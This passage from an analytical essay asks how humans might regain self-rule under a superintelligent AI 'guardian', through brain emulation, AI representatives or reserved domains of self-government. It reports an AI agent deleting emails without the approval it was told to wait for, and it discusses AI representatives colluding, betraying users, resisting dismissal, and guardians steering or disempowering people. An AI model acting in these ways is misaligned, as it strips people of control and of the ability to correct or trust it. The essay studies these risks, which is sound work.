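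In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led that report, writes that the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and require twenty electron microscopes running for about five years. Having people correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. That comes to $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. At the same rate, a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would cost roughly $9–26 trillion.

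The price of mapping the brain's connections has been falling quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts it at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects $1 by 2030, when a human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Human checking makes up almost all of the estimated cost of a mouse connectome, and AI is likely to take over that kind of work.

Modelling is harder to predict. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) names missing data, rather than slow computers, as the main obstacle. It warns of a widening gap between how much of a brain scientists can map and how much of its activity they can record. According to the report, a faithful emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a bee, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred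 million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, helps publicise an unclaimed $100,000 prize for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a preserved brain.

If emulation worked, it would offer people advantages that no embryo test or implant could. An emulated civil servant running a hundred times faster than a living one could do a year's reading in less than four days. If a country had too few people who understood pathogens, it could emulate the best one and make a thousand copies. The copies would be no wiser than the original, but they could still help, because governments are often short of time and expertise as well as wisdom.

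All these timetables assume that humans do the research. A superintelligent guardian that wanted people to become more capable might emulate a human brain in a few years, and might find methods nobody has thought of. It could do less to speed up embryo selection, since a baby would still take two decades to grow up.

### Whether people could catch up

AI would also improve while people enhanced themselves. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, and that the technology could mature in time to matter only if a worldwide moratorium held AI back. The first claim is plausible because an emulation has to copy what evolution produced, whereas AI developers can use any design that works, including anything useful they learn from brains.

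This objection is serious if people need to match the AI's abilities. It matters much less if they only need enough ability to run their own affairs, because they could reach that threshold while falling further behind the AI, as they did in the toy model with a fixed requirement.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov gives a different reason why people might never catch up. He supposes that AIs care about humanity slightly, enough to keep it alive and comfortable when this takes almost none of their resources. Superintelligent AIs would soon have every useful technology, so they could easily provide good medicine or an advanced brain implant. Matter and energy would still be scarce, because the reachable universe contains a limited amount and every AI could use more of it to think. The AIs would therefore give humanity excellent technology but only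 a tiny share of the matter and energy.

A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so people with a small share of the available matter could never grow into minds as large as those of the AIs in charge, however good their techniques were. Nesov thinks such people could live very well and still be permanently disempowered, because more resources are the one thing the AIs would be reluctant to give them.

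If Nesov is right, the guardian could give people many enhancements without meaning them to become its equals. A father might pay for his son to attend the best schools and still leave his whole estate to someone else. People would have to look at how the guardian divided land, energy and computers to judge whether they could become its equals.

Some readers of the post doubted its premise. One thought that slightly less concern for humans would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead to real power-sharing, so a comfortable outcome between the two was unstable. Another compared the sunlight Earth needs to a couple of dollars of a billionaire's fortune, and said that billionaires do not hand those dollars over. Nesov replied that people give plenty to charity, and that humanity as a whole is a conspicuous cause to give to.

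The ceiling may also be higher than it sounds. Nesov notes that signals between stars take years, so a mind that has to think quickly must fit around a single star. If humanity kept the solar system, its largest mind might not be much smaller than the largest fast AI, although the AIs could have billions of such minds. The argument also has little bearing on the lower target. People with a small share of the universe would have only that share to govern, which might take far less computation.

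Nesov himself expects superintelligent government in any future where humanity survives, but he doubts that people would need to escape from it. He compares it to physics, which governs every movement people make without coercing them. Anyone who worries about domination will find the comparison unconvincing, because a guardian, unlike physics, could change its mind about a person.

If humans could not keep up with superintelligence once it arrived, they could try to enhance themselves before building it. Nesov points out that almost all the universe's resources would still be there if humanity waited a thousand years. That would leave time for forty generations of embryo selection, but every government and laboratory would have to hold back for the whole period.

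### Who would be leaving

Suppose a woman has her brain scanned to escape wardship, and the emulation proves able to govern itself. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), doubts that the woman would have gained anything. If she survived the scan, she would still be a ward, while someone with her memories began a new life in the computer. If the scan destroyed her brain, the person in the computer would be the same as in the first case, so it is hard to see why her death should turn a copy into her. One reader of Nesov's post similarly thought that a reconstructed version of himself would be "more like a twin brother".

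Some philosophers reply that a person is a pattern of information, which can move from a brain to a computer as a song can move from a record to a file. Schneider thinks this view creates a problem for enhancement in general, because a drastic enhancement changes the pattern and so might replace the person even if she kept her own brain.

Agar objects to drastic enhancement for a related reason. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that much of what people value matters to them because they are human, so beings far beyond human limits might no longer care about it. A woman might want self-government so that her village can decide how to bring up its children and bury its dead. If the enhancement that enabled her to leave wardship also made her lose interest in the village, she would no longer have her original reasons for leaving.

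These objections seem to prove too much, because they would also apply to growing up. A woman of forty has almost none of the memories, opinions or interests she had at two, yet nobody thinks that growing up killed the toddler. That change took decades, though, and she was much the same from one year to the next. McMahan's radically limited adult, who would have little reason of his own to want normal abilities, faces an equally large change all at once. People who became slightly more capable every year might keep their identity in a way that someone who woke up as a superintelligence would not.

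A slow change that stopped early would pose the least risk to people's identity, and might be enough to reach the lower target. Parity would require people to change until the AI no longer surpassed them, and by then it might be doubtful whether those who left wardship were the same people who had been under it.

Enhancement is less doubtful as a way out if the ward is humanity rather than any particular person. Nesov defines "the future of humanity" to include every mind that develops out of present civilisation, even if few of them are biological humans. By his definition, humanity would leave wardship if a society of emulations governed itself, just as India became independent although many people who had wanted independence had died by then. That might satisfy someone who cares about the species, but it would not restore the vote of a living person who wanted it back.

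### New guardians

Enhancement might also reach some people long before others. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families already buy a potential genetic advantage that others cannot. A few IQ points will not create a ruling class, especially if genetic scores are as weak as their critics believe, but whole brain emulation could. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the first uploaded human would be cut off from the rest of humanity, and would be very powerful because he could think fast and rewrite his own mind. He could staff a government by copying himself a million times.

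Enhanced people might use Wikler's argument to claim the right to restrict everyone else for their own good. Ordinary people would then have exchanged an AI guardian for a human one. The human guardian would at least have been a child once, and he might love a sister who was not enhanced. But ordinary people could not be sure that he was kind. The assumption so far has been that the AI guardian means well, and it does not extend to an enhanced human such as the first billionaire to have himself uploaded.

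Enhanced humans could still be useful as inspectors. If a few thousand of them could follow the guardian's reasoning, they could warn everyone else about its mistakes. Everyone else would need to be able to replace the inspectors without understanding all of their work, as voters can replace a finance minister. Offering enhancement to everybody would make this easier, though some people would refuse on religious or other grounds, and they should keep their right to vote.

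### Who would own the technology

Since a superintelligence would be far better than people at neuroscience, it would probably invent, manufacture and maintain the enhancements. In 2020 the American company Second Sight, which had given more than 350 blind people partial sight with eye implants, ran out of money and stopped supporting the implants. Some later failed, and nobody could repair them. If a whole population relied on implants to govern itself, its guardian could take away that ability without forbidding anything, by no longer sending replacement parts.

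The guardian could also decide what the enhancements did. Schaefer and colleagues mention that someone hoping for a more cooperative society might alter people's minds to make them more open to social influence, and that this would reduce their autonomy. A guardian might sincerely regard such a change as an improvement, and the people it altered might agree.

People could partly protect themselves by insisting on enhancements that humans could inspect, build and repair without the guardian, although this would rule out many of the most powerful ones. The weaker methods are also harder to take away. Once a child has been born from a selected embryo, no company or AI can withdraw the few points of IQ she may have gained. An implant, however, needs parts and software from its maker. An emulated person would always need a computer and electricity, and whoever controlled them could pause her,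 slow her down or copy her without asking.

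## Acting through AI representatives

People who could not or would not enhance themselves might still have a say through an AI representative as capable as their guardian. A town that cannot understand a 4,000-page treaty could send an AI that can, much as a tenant who cannot understand a lease sends a solicitor. However, the AI might become a second guardian instead of representing the town.

### Delegates and trustees

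A representative acts for other people, and its decisions count as theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow the preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgement about what is best. If a town told its AI representative to reject a dam, a delegate would reject it, but a trustee might accept it because it had calculated that the town would otherwise flood.

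The politician Edmund Burke was a famous trustee. In 1774 he told the voters of Bristol that once they had chosen him, he was a member of Parliament, not a member of Bristol. He then went against their wishes on Irish trade and Catholic rights, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election because he was going to lose. Burke could use his own judgement without becoming the voters' guardian because they could vote him out.

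Burke's theory went further than his practice. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that Burke thought of interests as objective, existing apart from the people who have them. On this view, Bristol's members could represent Birmingham, which elected none of its own, because both were trading towns. An AI guardian could claim to represent humanity in the same way, by working out humanity's interests without asking anyone.

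Pitkin thought theorists should not try to explain away the tension between delegates and trustees. She also described a formal side of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is how representatives get their position, and accountability is how the people they represent can make them answer for their actions. A ward usually can neither authorise a guardian nor hold one accountable.

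### Whether a ward can appoint anyone

Thomas Hobbes saw the problem with authorisation in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He compared a representative to an actor, and called the person whose words and deeds the actor performs the author. Things such as bridges can never be authors, but an overseer can act for a bridge with its owner's authority. Hobbes thought guardians represent children and the mad in a similar way. While these wards lack reason, they "can be no Authors" of what a guardian does for them, so whoever has the right to govern them must authorise the guardian instead. They become authors only if they recover their reason and judge that the guardian acted reasonably.

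A competent adult who asks an AI to sell her car is clearly an author. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that such an agent needs no rights of its own, because it is only the means by which she uses a right she already has. But a ward has lost the right she would be lending to the agent. If a superintelligence had taken over treaties because people could not judge them, it might say that people could not authorise anyone else to judge treaties either. It might then assign them a representative they had not authorised, just as the bridge does not authorise its overseer.

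People can reasonably reply that choosing a representative takes less ability than doing the representative's job. A man who cannot understand his heart operation can still choose a surgeon sensibly, and a woman in the early stages of dementia may be able to put her daughter in charge of investments she can no longer follow. People could also appoint their representatives before any wardship began, as a healthy man signs a power of attorney in case he later loses capacity. The weakness is that he generally also needs capacity to cancel it.

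### Help instead of substitution

The most promising human model is supported decision-making, in which a disabled person gets help to make a decision instead of having someone else make it. Article 12 of the UN's 2006 disability convention recognises that disabled people have legal capacity equal to that of others, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. The committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article in its 2014 General Comment No. 1, which distinguishes legal capacity, the standing to make decisions that count in law, from mental capacity, the skill of making them. The committee held that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity, so states should replace guardianship with support rather than offer both.

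Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability wants to move house. A guardian would choose a flat and sign the lease for her. A supporter would visit several flats with her, explain the lease in plain words and remind her that she disliked the noisy one, but she would sign the lease herself. Jamie Beck of Indiana regained her rights in court with an agreement of this kind. If a serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, the committee wants supporters to act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's best interests. The person must also be free to refuse support, or to change or end it at any time.

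The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers apply a similar idea to people who cannot work out on their own what a good life would be. Liberal philosophers usually expect each adult to have her own view of the good. Francis and Silvers argue that a disabled person's view can still be her own when someone else does some of the thinking behind it. They compare this assisted thinking to a prosthetic leg, which does part of the work of walking although the wearer is the one who walks.

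For example, a man who does not speak may become calm near water. His sister takes him swimming, sees that he loves it, and over several years helps him arrange his week around the pool and a part-time job there. She supplies the words and the planning, but the plan is still his in an important sense, because she would have dropped it if he had hated the pool. A superintelligence could perhaps help in the same way a village whose people dislike a proposal but cannot explain why.

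Critics worry that the supporter may be the one making the decision. The sister chooses what her brother tries, so if she hates swimming, he may never get to try it. The legal scholars Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell warned in 2013 that supporters could manipulate people with little oversight, and that researchers knew very little about how supported decisions were made in practice. A guardian at least has to answer to a court. The UN committee asks states to protect people from undue influence, and lists fear, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of it. But a superintelligence might be able to steer someone without any sign a human could recognise.

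Others object that supported decision-making cannot always replace substitute decision-making. When supporters interpret the will of a man in a coma, they are making his decision, even if the law treats this as support. When Canada and Australia joined the convention, they declared that they could keep substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

### Instructing something much cleverer

A human supporter may be better than the disabled person at reading a lease, though relatives, lawyers and judges can read it too and check the supporter's work. But people would have to instruct, judge and dismiss an AI representative more capable than any of them. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, might not work on AI agents that nobody can interpret and that act at enormous speed and scale.

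In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer examines the problem of giving instructions. He imagines that ants have somehow obtained the services of humans, who do what the ants want as the ants understand it, rather than what humans think is good for ants. He sets aside whether the humans would obey. He tells the story through seven fictional memoirs by ant-aligned humans.

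In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant has the concept, and they work on contentedly while an infection destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover the land with anteater farms to have more to kill. In later memoirs, the humans study disease. Some are allowed only to give the ants information, but they cannot explain a fungus to them. Others are allowed to act, but only in ways an ant could recognise, so they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal. In the sixth memoir, humans treat the ant hill as sacred and unchangeable, and fill the galaxy with people working to protect it.

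The last memoir is by a spaceship engineer. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has considered what ants would want if they understood what humans do, and has concluded that some of them would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. The engineer knows that the Council was divided. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that understood it would have to be very different from real ants.

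The humans who may do only what ants understand act as delegates, and this limit means they let the colonies die. The Council acts as a trustee, and no ant can tell whether its decisions are right. Its method is also uncomfortably close to the UN committee's standard of "best interpretation of will and preferences". The man at the pool can show his sister that she has misread his wishes by being miserable there, but nobody can learn from an ant's behaviour what it would think of relativity.

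Unlike Conitzer's ants, people can give instructions about things they do not understand, such as "ask us first", "do nothing you can't undo" or "explain it to three people we trust". An AI that waited until people understood might withhold its equivalent of the antifungal, but people could decide to accept that risk, and could make an exception for medicine. Conitzer also considers whether humans, with a lot of effort and help, could still usefully weigh in on a superintelligence's decisions. He finds this more plausible than AI stopping only slightly above the human level, but does not see how anyone could be confident of it.

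Conitzer sets aside disobedience, but it is already a problem. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) report in *Designing Loyalty* that a security researcher at Meta asked an AI agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval, and that the agent deleted them without waiting.

### What happened when AI bargained for people

People might not be able to tell whether their representative had done well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. An AI interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then haggled over more than 500 real items, with $100 to spend for each person and nobody able to intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

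Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without telling anyone which was real. In two of the four versions, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, made about two fewer deals than those represented by Opus, and got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was, to the same buyer. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent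 to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

This was a small pilot with volunteers from an AI company, but the result is worrying for anyone who hopes to judge representatives by the deals they get. Anthropic could see the disadvantage only because it had run the same market four times, whereas a town that accepted a treaty would never see the one a better representative would have got.

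Earlier models showed the same kind of gap. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and houses as both buyer and seller. A weak buyer paid about 2% more, and a weak seller took in about 9.5% less, than in a negotiation between two strong agents. Some weak agents also exceeded their users' budgets. The worst did so in about 12% of cases, and the better models in less than 3%.

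Better models make fewer of these blunders. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), one side accepted a loss in 22.4% of deals by the weakest models, 0.6% of deals by mid-level models, and no deals by the best models. But an agent that never accepts a loss may still get much less than its opponent.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. In contrast to Anthropic's market, the text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in results, and using a better model made little difference. One possible reason is that these people wrote a whole strategy and could test it as often as they liked before submitting it. Skill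 at instructing an AI, which the paper calls "machine fluency", might therefore become a new source of inequality.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out that people may also differ in whether they have an agent and how many they can run. A guardian with a million copies of itself would have a large advantage over a town with one AI representative, even if each copy was no cleverer than that representative.

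People may also respond less favourably to an AI's offers than to a human's. In experiments reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human earned about 7 pence more from a two-player agreement than players labelled as AI. The gap also appeared when the label described the AI as acting for a person.

Keeping control may leave people worse off too. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that bargained better than most people. As an advisor it recommended a move, as a coach it commented on the player's own plan, and as a delegate it acted without asking. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the advisor and 19% the delegate. But only groups with access to the delegate seemed to gain. On a scale where 1 is the best possible total, groups without AI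 reached 0.54, and access to the delegate added about 0.08. Players who got advice often changed or ignored good offers.

The evidence for this gain is weak. The gain was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.033) but not after (*p* = 0.10), and players had only sixty seconds a turn, ten of which they typically spent waiting for the AI. If the result holds up, a guardian could cite it as a reason to stop consulting people. Those people could answer that they were willing to lose a few chips to keep the decision.

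### Keeping a representative loyal

The law already has rules for agents who know more than the people they serve. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of Kolt's article, explains that under the common law, human agents have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the interests of the person they serve before their own. This duty is harder to apply to an AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a company can give its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it has no single person to be loyal to.

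In July 2026 the American senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to impose such duties on AI agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would forbid an agent to benefit itself at the user's expense. The agent would have to keep records the user could see, get the user's specific consent before passing their authority to another AI, and be easy to dismiss. No contract could remove these protections. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill, which is before a Senate committee, does not settle when an agent's actions legally bind the user or who pays for its mistakes.

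The draft also raises Burke's problem. It says an agent must not act against the user's directions or in a way that will foreseeably harm her. If she tells it to make a ruinous purchase, it can satisfy both duties only by doing nothing. That may be sensible for shopping, but an AI that represented a town under the same rule could veto anything it considered harmful, much as a guardian can.

Fiduciary duties also require someone who can detect and punish breaches. Genasci Smith and her co-authors want to place the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They argue that requiring companies to disclose conflicts of interest is not enough, because a user may never see the options her agent rejected. A court could fine a company for hiding a cheaper flight, but it would have trouble telling a betrayal from a good compromise in a treaty if nobody could follow the representative's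 reasoning.

Rival representatives could help the town detect traps in the treaty. The town could ask three AIs from different makers to read it separately, and reward each for finding traps that the others missed. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. But the debaters could quote the story, and people can understand a story once they are shown the right passage. Debate would help less if no human could understand the crucial step in an argument, or if the AIs colluded.

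People could also check outcomes, ideally against predictions. If the representative says that the dam will keep the river below three metres, the town can measure the river. This works well when results come soon and people can measure them for themselves. It is little help in judging a decision whose effects take a century, and a representative could build an excellent record on small matters before betraying people on a large one.

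Dismissal takes the least expertise, because people can dismiss a representative just for making them uneasy. A representative that nobody can fire is hard to tell from a guardian, although Hinton was glad that nobody can fire a mother. For dismissal to be easy, people would need a replacement ready, and the old representative would have to hand over its records and control nothing they depended on. They would also have to resist its arguments for staying. The best protection might be an appointment that expires unless people renew it, so that the representative could not stay just by talking them out of removing it.

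### When representation is exit

An AI representative would give people access to better understanding, but it would not by itself change who had the final say. If the town's AI made an excellent case against the dam and the guardian could build it anyway, the townspeople would still be wards. But the representative could be worth having, as a lawyer is for a woman asking a court to end her guardianship, even though she remains a ward until the court agrees.

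If the guardian had to accept the representative's refusal, but the townspeople could neither overrule nor replace the representative, they would have left one guardian for another. The same would be true if the first guardian had chosen the representative or could secretly adjust its goals. Calling the representative a trustee would not change this, since Burke's voters could remove him.

Acting through an AI representative would count as exit from wardship if people chose the representative themselves, could reject its advice and dismiss it without anyone's permission, and could rely on the guardian to stop when the representative refused on their behalf. They might still instruct it badly and get worse terms than a cleverer people would, but free adults often sign bad contracts without becoming wards. Exit could also be partial. People might use an AI only as an adviser on schools, where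 they can judge its suggestions, and trust it to act alone on the technical details of the power grid, while the guardian kept its veto on pathogens.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because something has to make the guardian stop. If the AI representatives were the only ones strong enough to do that, people's freedom would depend on their loyalty. A country similarly depends on the loyalty of its army, but soldiers are citizens with families at home, and AI representatives would have no such reason to side with the people they served.

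## Reserved domains of human self-rule

A reserved domain is a set of matters, or a territory, in which a weaker community decides for itself and the stronger power is bound not to intervene. People might prefer to settle in advance which decisions are theirs, because an AI representative would have to persuade or stop the guardian each time a new decision came up. They would then only have to run their own part, without matching the guardian's abilities or understanding its plans for everything else.

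### A path across a field

A farmer sells a field to a rich neighbour but keeps the right to walk across it to the river. The neighbour cannot take that right away, because he never bought it, and anyone who buys the field from him must also let the farmer cross. The neighbour's shepherd crosses the field as part of his job, until the neighbour dismisses him. A schoolgirl uses the same path as a short cut. Nobody has ever objected, but she may have to take the road if the neighbour puts a bull in the field.

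Three people walk a path across a neighbour's land. The farmer has a reserved right to use it, the shepherd has a delegated power, and the neighbour merely tolerates the girl. The difference shows only when the neighbour wants them gone. Even the farmer's right is worth very little if the neighbour also settles disputes about where the path runs, and may rule that it runs through the bog. Whole communities can be in the shepherd's position. The British Parliament created the Greater London Council, quarrelled with its leaders and abolished it in 1986, and Londoners had no legal way to stop it.

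### Who draws the boundary

International lawyers argued about this in a dispute over nationality. In November 1921, France and the local authorities in the French protectorates of Tunis and Morocco issued decrees giving French nationality to many people born there whose parents had also been born there. Some were British subjects, and Britain objected. France replied that nationality was its own affair. The League of Nations could not make recommendations on matters that international law left solely to one state.

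The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923) placed nationality, in principle, within a state's "reserved domain". But the Court called the contents of that domain "an essentially relative question", which depended on how international relations developed. A state could lose its exclusive say over a subject by making treaties about it. The Court found that Britain's legal arguments were serious enough to bear on the dispute, and this was sufficient without proof that a treaty restricted France.

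The domain has since shrunk. Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)* collects later commentary, including the view that states must now avoid leaving people stateless and must not discriminate in granting nationality. Most people would welcome these rules, but they show that a reserved domain can shrink for good reasons, without anyone breaking a promise.

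France had claimed the domain for territories where it was the stronger power. The Court answered that a protecting state's powers there depended on its treaties with the protected state and on what other states had recognised. The Institut de Droit International (1932), an association of international lawyers, resolved that no state with an interest in a dispute could decide alone whether the matter fell within its exclusive domain. By that standard, neither people nor their AI guardian could decide alone where the boundary between them lies.

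### A right good against everyone except the guardian

Native American tribes have the longest experience of self-rule inside a much stronger state that calls itself their guardian. They governed themselves before the United States existed, so American law mostly treats their powers as ones they kept.

In a treaty ratified in 1859, the Yakama people of what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their "usual and accustomed places". Landowners on the Columbia River later installed fish wheels, machines that scoop salmon out of the water, and kept the Yakama away. Their lawyers argued that a fish wheel was simply a better method, as a combined harvester is better than a sickle. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United States v. Winans* (1905). It held that white fishermen could use modern equipment but could not use it to take over the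 fishing places, because a better tool did not enlarge anyone's share of a common right. The Court described the treaty as "a grant of right from" the Yakama, who still had whatever they had not granted. By the same reasoning, being far better at farming, fishing or mining would not give an AI the right to push people off what they had kept.

Two years earlier, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court had held that Congress, as the Indians' guardian, could override their treaties. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache said that no sale of their shared land was valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1900 Congress opened about two million acres of it to settlers, relying on a later agreement with the tribes. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf said that too few men had signed the agreement and that interpreters had misrepresented it. The Court declined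 to examine these claims, holding that judges had to presume Congress's good faith and could not question its motives. It called the loss of the land "a mere change in the form of investment" and reasoned that if the treaty bound Congress, Congress would be helpless in "a possible emergency" whenever the Indians refused consent.

The Court also quoted an earlier decision that called the tribes "wards of the nation" and based the government's power on their weakness, which it attributed largely to the government's own dealings with them. Between 1887 and 1934 the Kiowa lost more than 90% of their land, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*. In 1955 a federal commission awarded the three tribes $2 million for land the government had taken illegally.

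In the 1950s Congress ended its relationship with some tribes, including the Menominee of Wisconsin. But in 1975 it passed the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act, which lets tribes take over schools, clinics and police forces that federal agencies had run for them, along with the federal money. The tribes' control is conditional, because Congress sets the budgets and officials can take a programme back if it endangers people. It has still been useful, because a tribe that has run a hospital for thirty years has people who know how to run one.

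The U.S. Supreme Court's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) then recognized a domain that many people thought had disappeared. Treaties in the 1830s had promised the Creek Nation a permanent home in what became Oklahoma. The state had long prosecuted Native Americans there as if the reservation no longer existed, and most of the city of Tulsa now stands on it. By five votes to four, the Court held that the reservation survived because Congress, which can break such promises only by saying so clearly, had never done so. Long practice and the arrival of settlers were not enough to end it. If they were, Justice Gorsuch wrote, a state could nullify the promises "with enough time and patience".

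In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the other way, again by five votes to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta*, the state may now prosecute crimes by non-Indians against Indians on reservations, alongside the federal government. The reservation's borders did not change, but the state gained power inside them. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, quotes the majority's premise that "Indian country is part of the State". Gorsuch dissented. Justice Ginsburg had died between the two cases, and her replacement, Justice Barrett, took the opposite side.

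American judges are still deciding where these boundaries lie. In October 2026 a federal court ruled two to one against the Pawnee Nation over who controls environmental rules on tribal land in Oklahoma (Wild, 2026, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*). A month later an appeals court heard arguments about whether the Osage reservation still exists and whether the Creek Nation can prosecute Native people from other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). Winning such cases also gives tribes more work. KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026) describes the burden on the neighbouring Choctaw Nation, which could use its recovered powers only because it had courts to expand.

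### Åland, Hong Kong and North Sentinel

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands that belongs to Finland and has about 30,000 people. When Finland became independent in 1917, most islanders wanted to join Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland, which promised to protect their language, land and self-government. Åland's parliament now makes the laws on schools, health care and most local matters, and people generally need a special local status to buy land there. Finland's parliament cannot change the law that sets out these powers unless Åland's parliament agrees by a two-thirds majority. Finland's president can block an Åland law only on limited grounds and after consulting Finland's Supreme Court. The League's supervision ended when the League dissolved in 1946, but Åland's powers have grown since.

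China made a more detailed promise about Hong Kong in a 1984 treaty with Britain. After China took back the territory in 1997, Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy and keep its way of life for fifty years. But the Standing Committee of China's national legislature has the final say over Hong Kong's constitution. In 1999 the committee reinterpreted the constitution after Hong Kong's highest court had ruled on who could live there. A Chinese government paper stated in 2014 that Hong Kong's autonomy came solely from the central government's authorisation, which made it a delegated power like the shepherd's. After huge protests in 2019, the committee imposed a national security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature, and in 2021 Beijing cut the share of the legislature's seats that voters fill directly from half to less than a quarter. Britain called this a breach of the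 treaty but had no way to enforce the treaty.

The people of North Sentinel, a small Indian island in the Bay of Bengal, have signed no treaty and probably do not know that India exists. They shoot arrows at most people who land. In 1880 a British officer carried off an elderly couple and four children. The couple soon died, and he sent the children back with presents. India bars outsiders from approaching the island, partly because its people may have no immunity to common diseases, and in the 1990s it stopped its own regular visits. When islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, the police did not go ashore to arrest anyone. Few communities rule themselves so completely, but a future Indian government could change the policy, and the islanders would have no warning before boats arrived.

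| | Origin | Guarantor | Judge of the boundary | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tribes | Older than the United States; kept by treaty | The United States | US courts, but Congress can override | Large losses, partial recovery |
| Åland | League settlement of 1921 and Finnish law | The League until 1946, then mainly Finland's own constitution | Finnish president and Supreme Court | Held and grew |
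| Hong Kong | Treaty of 1984 and Chinese law | Britain, on paper | China's legislature | Shrank from 1999, sharply after 2020 |
| North Sentinel | Never effectively governed from outside | India's policy of staying away | Indian officials | Held so far |

### Why some held

The difference lies in who could change the terms and who judged whether they were kept, not in how strong the written promise was. In Hong Kong and the Kiowa case, the stronger power could change the terms alone and was the final judge of whether it had kept them. Åland's islanders came to have a veto over changes, and the officials who police the boundary have to listen to judges they do not control. Åland's written promise was at first no firmer than the Kiowa treaty, which had an exact voting rule, or Hong Kong's, which was registered at the United Nations.

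The stakes may explain these outcomes as much as the institutions do. Finland loses little by letting 30,000 people run their own schools, and India has no use for North Sentinel. Congress wanted the Kiowa's land for settlers, and Beijing saw the protests in Hong Kong as a threat to its rule. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since they were chosen because they are well known. A sceptic could say that reserved domains last as long as the stronger power doesn't much want what is inside them. *McGirt* counts a little against this view, because Oklahoma badly wanted to keep its authority over Tulsa and lost, although it lost to a court backed by a still stronger power.

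A superintelligence might have little use for the inside of a human town, since most of the matter and energy in the solar system lies elsewhere. It would care much more if the town could build something dangerous.

### What people might keep

Family life, language, religion, schooling, local law and the use of land are the obvious candidates for human self-rule. People have run all of them for thousands of years, and a bad decision mostly affects those who make it or live nearby. Åland's list of self-governed subjects is similar. Humans could also govern a whole territory except for a few named subjects, so that they would not have to list in advance everything they might one day want to decide. Rost tests an arrangement of this kind, in which human institutions keep every subject they have not expressly handed over.

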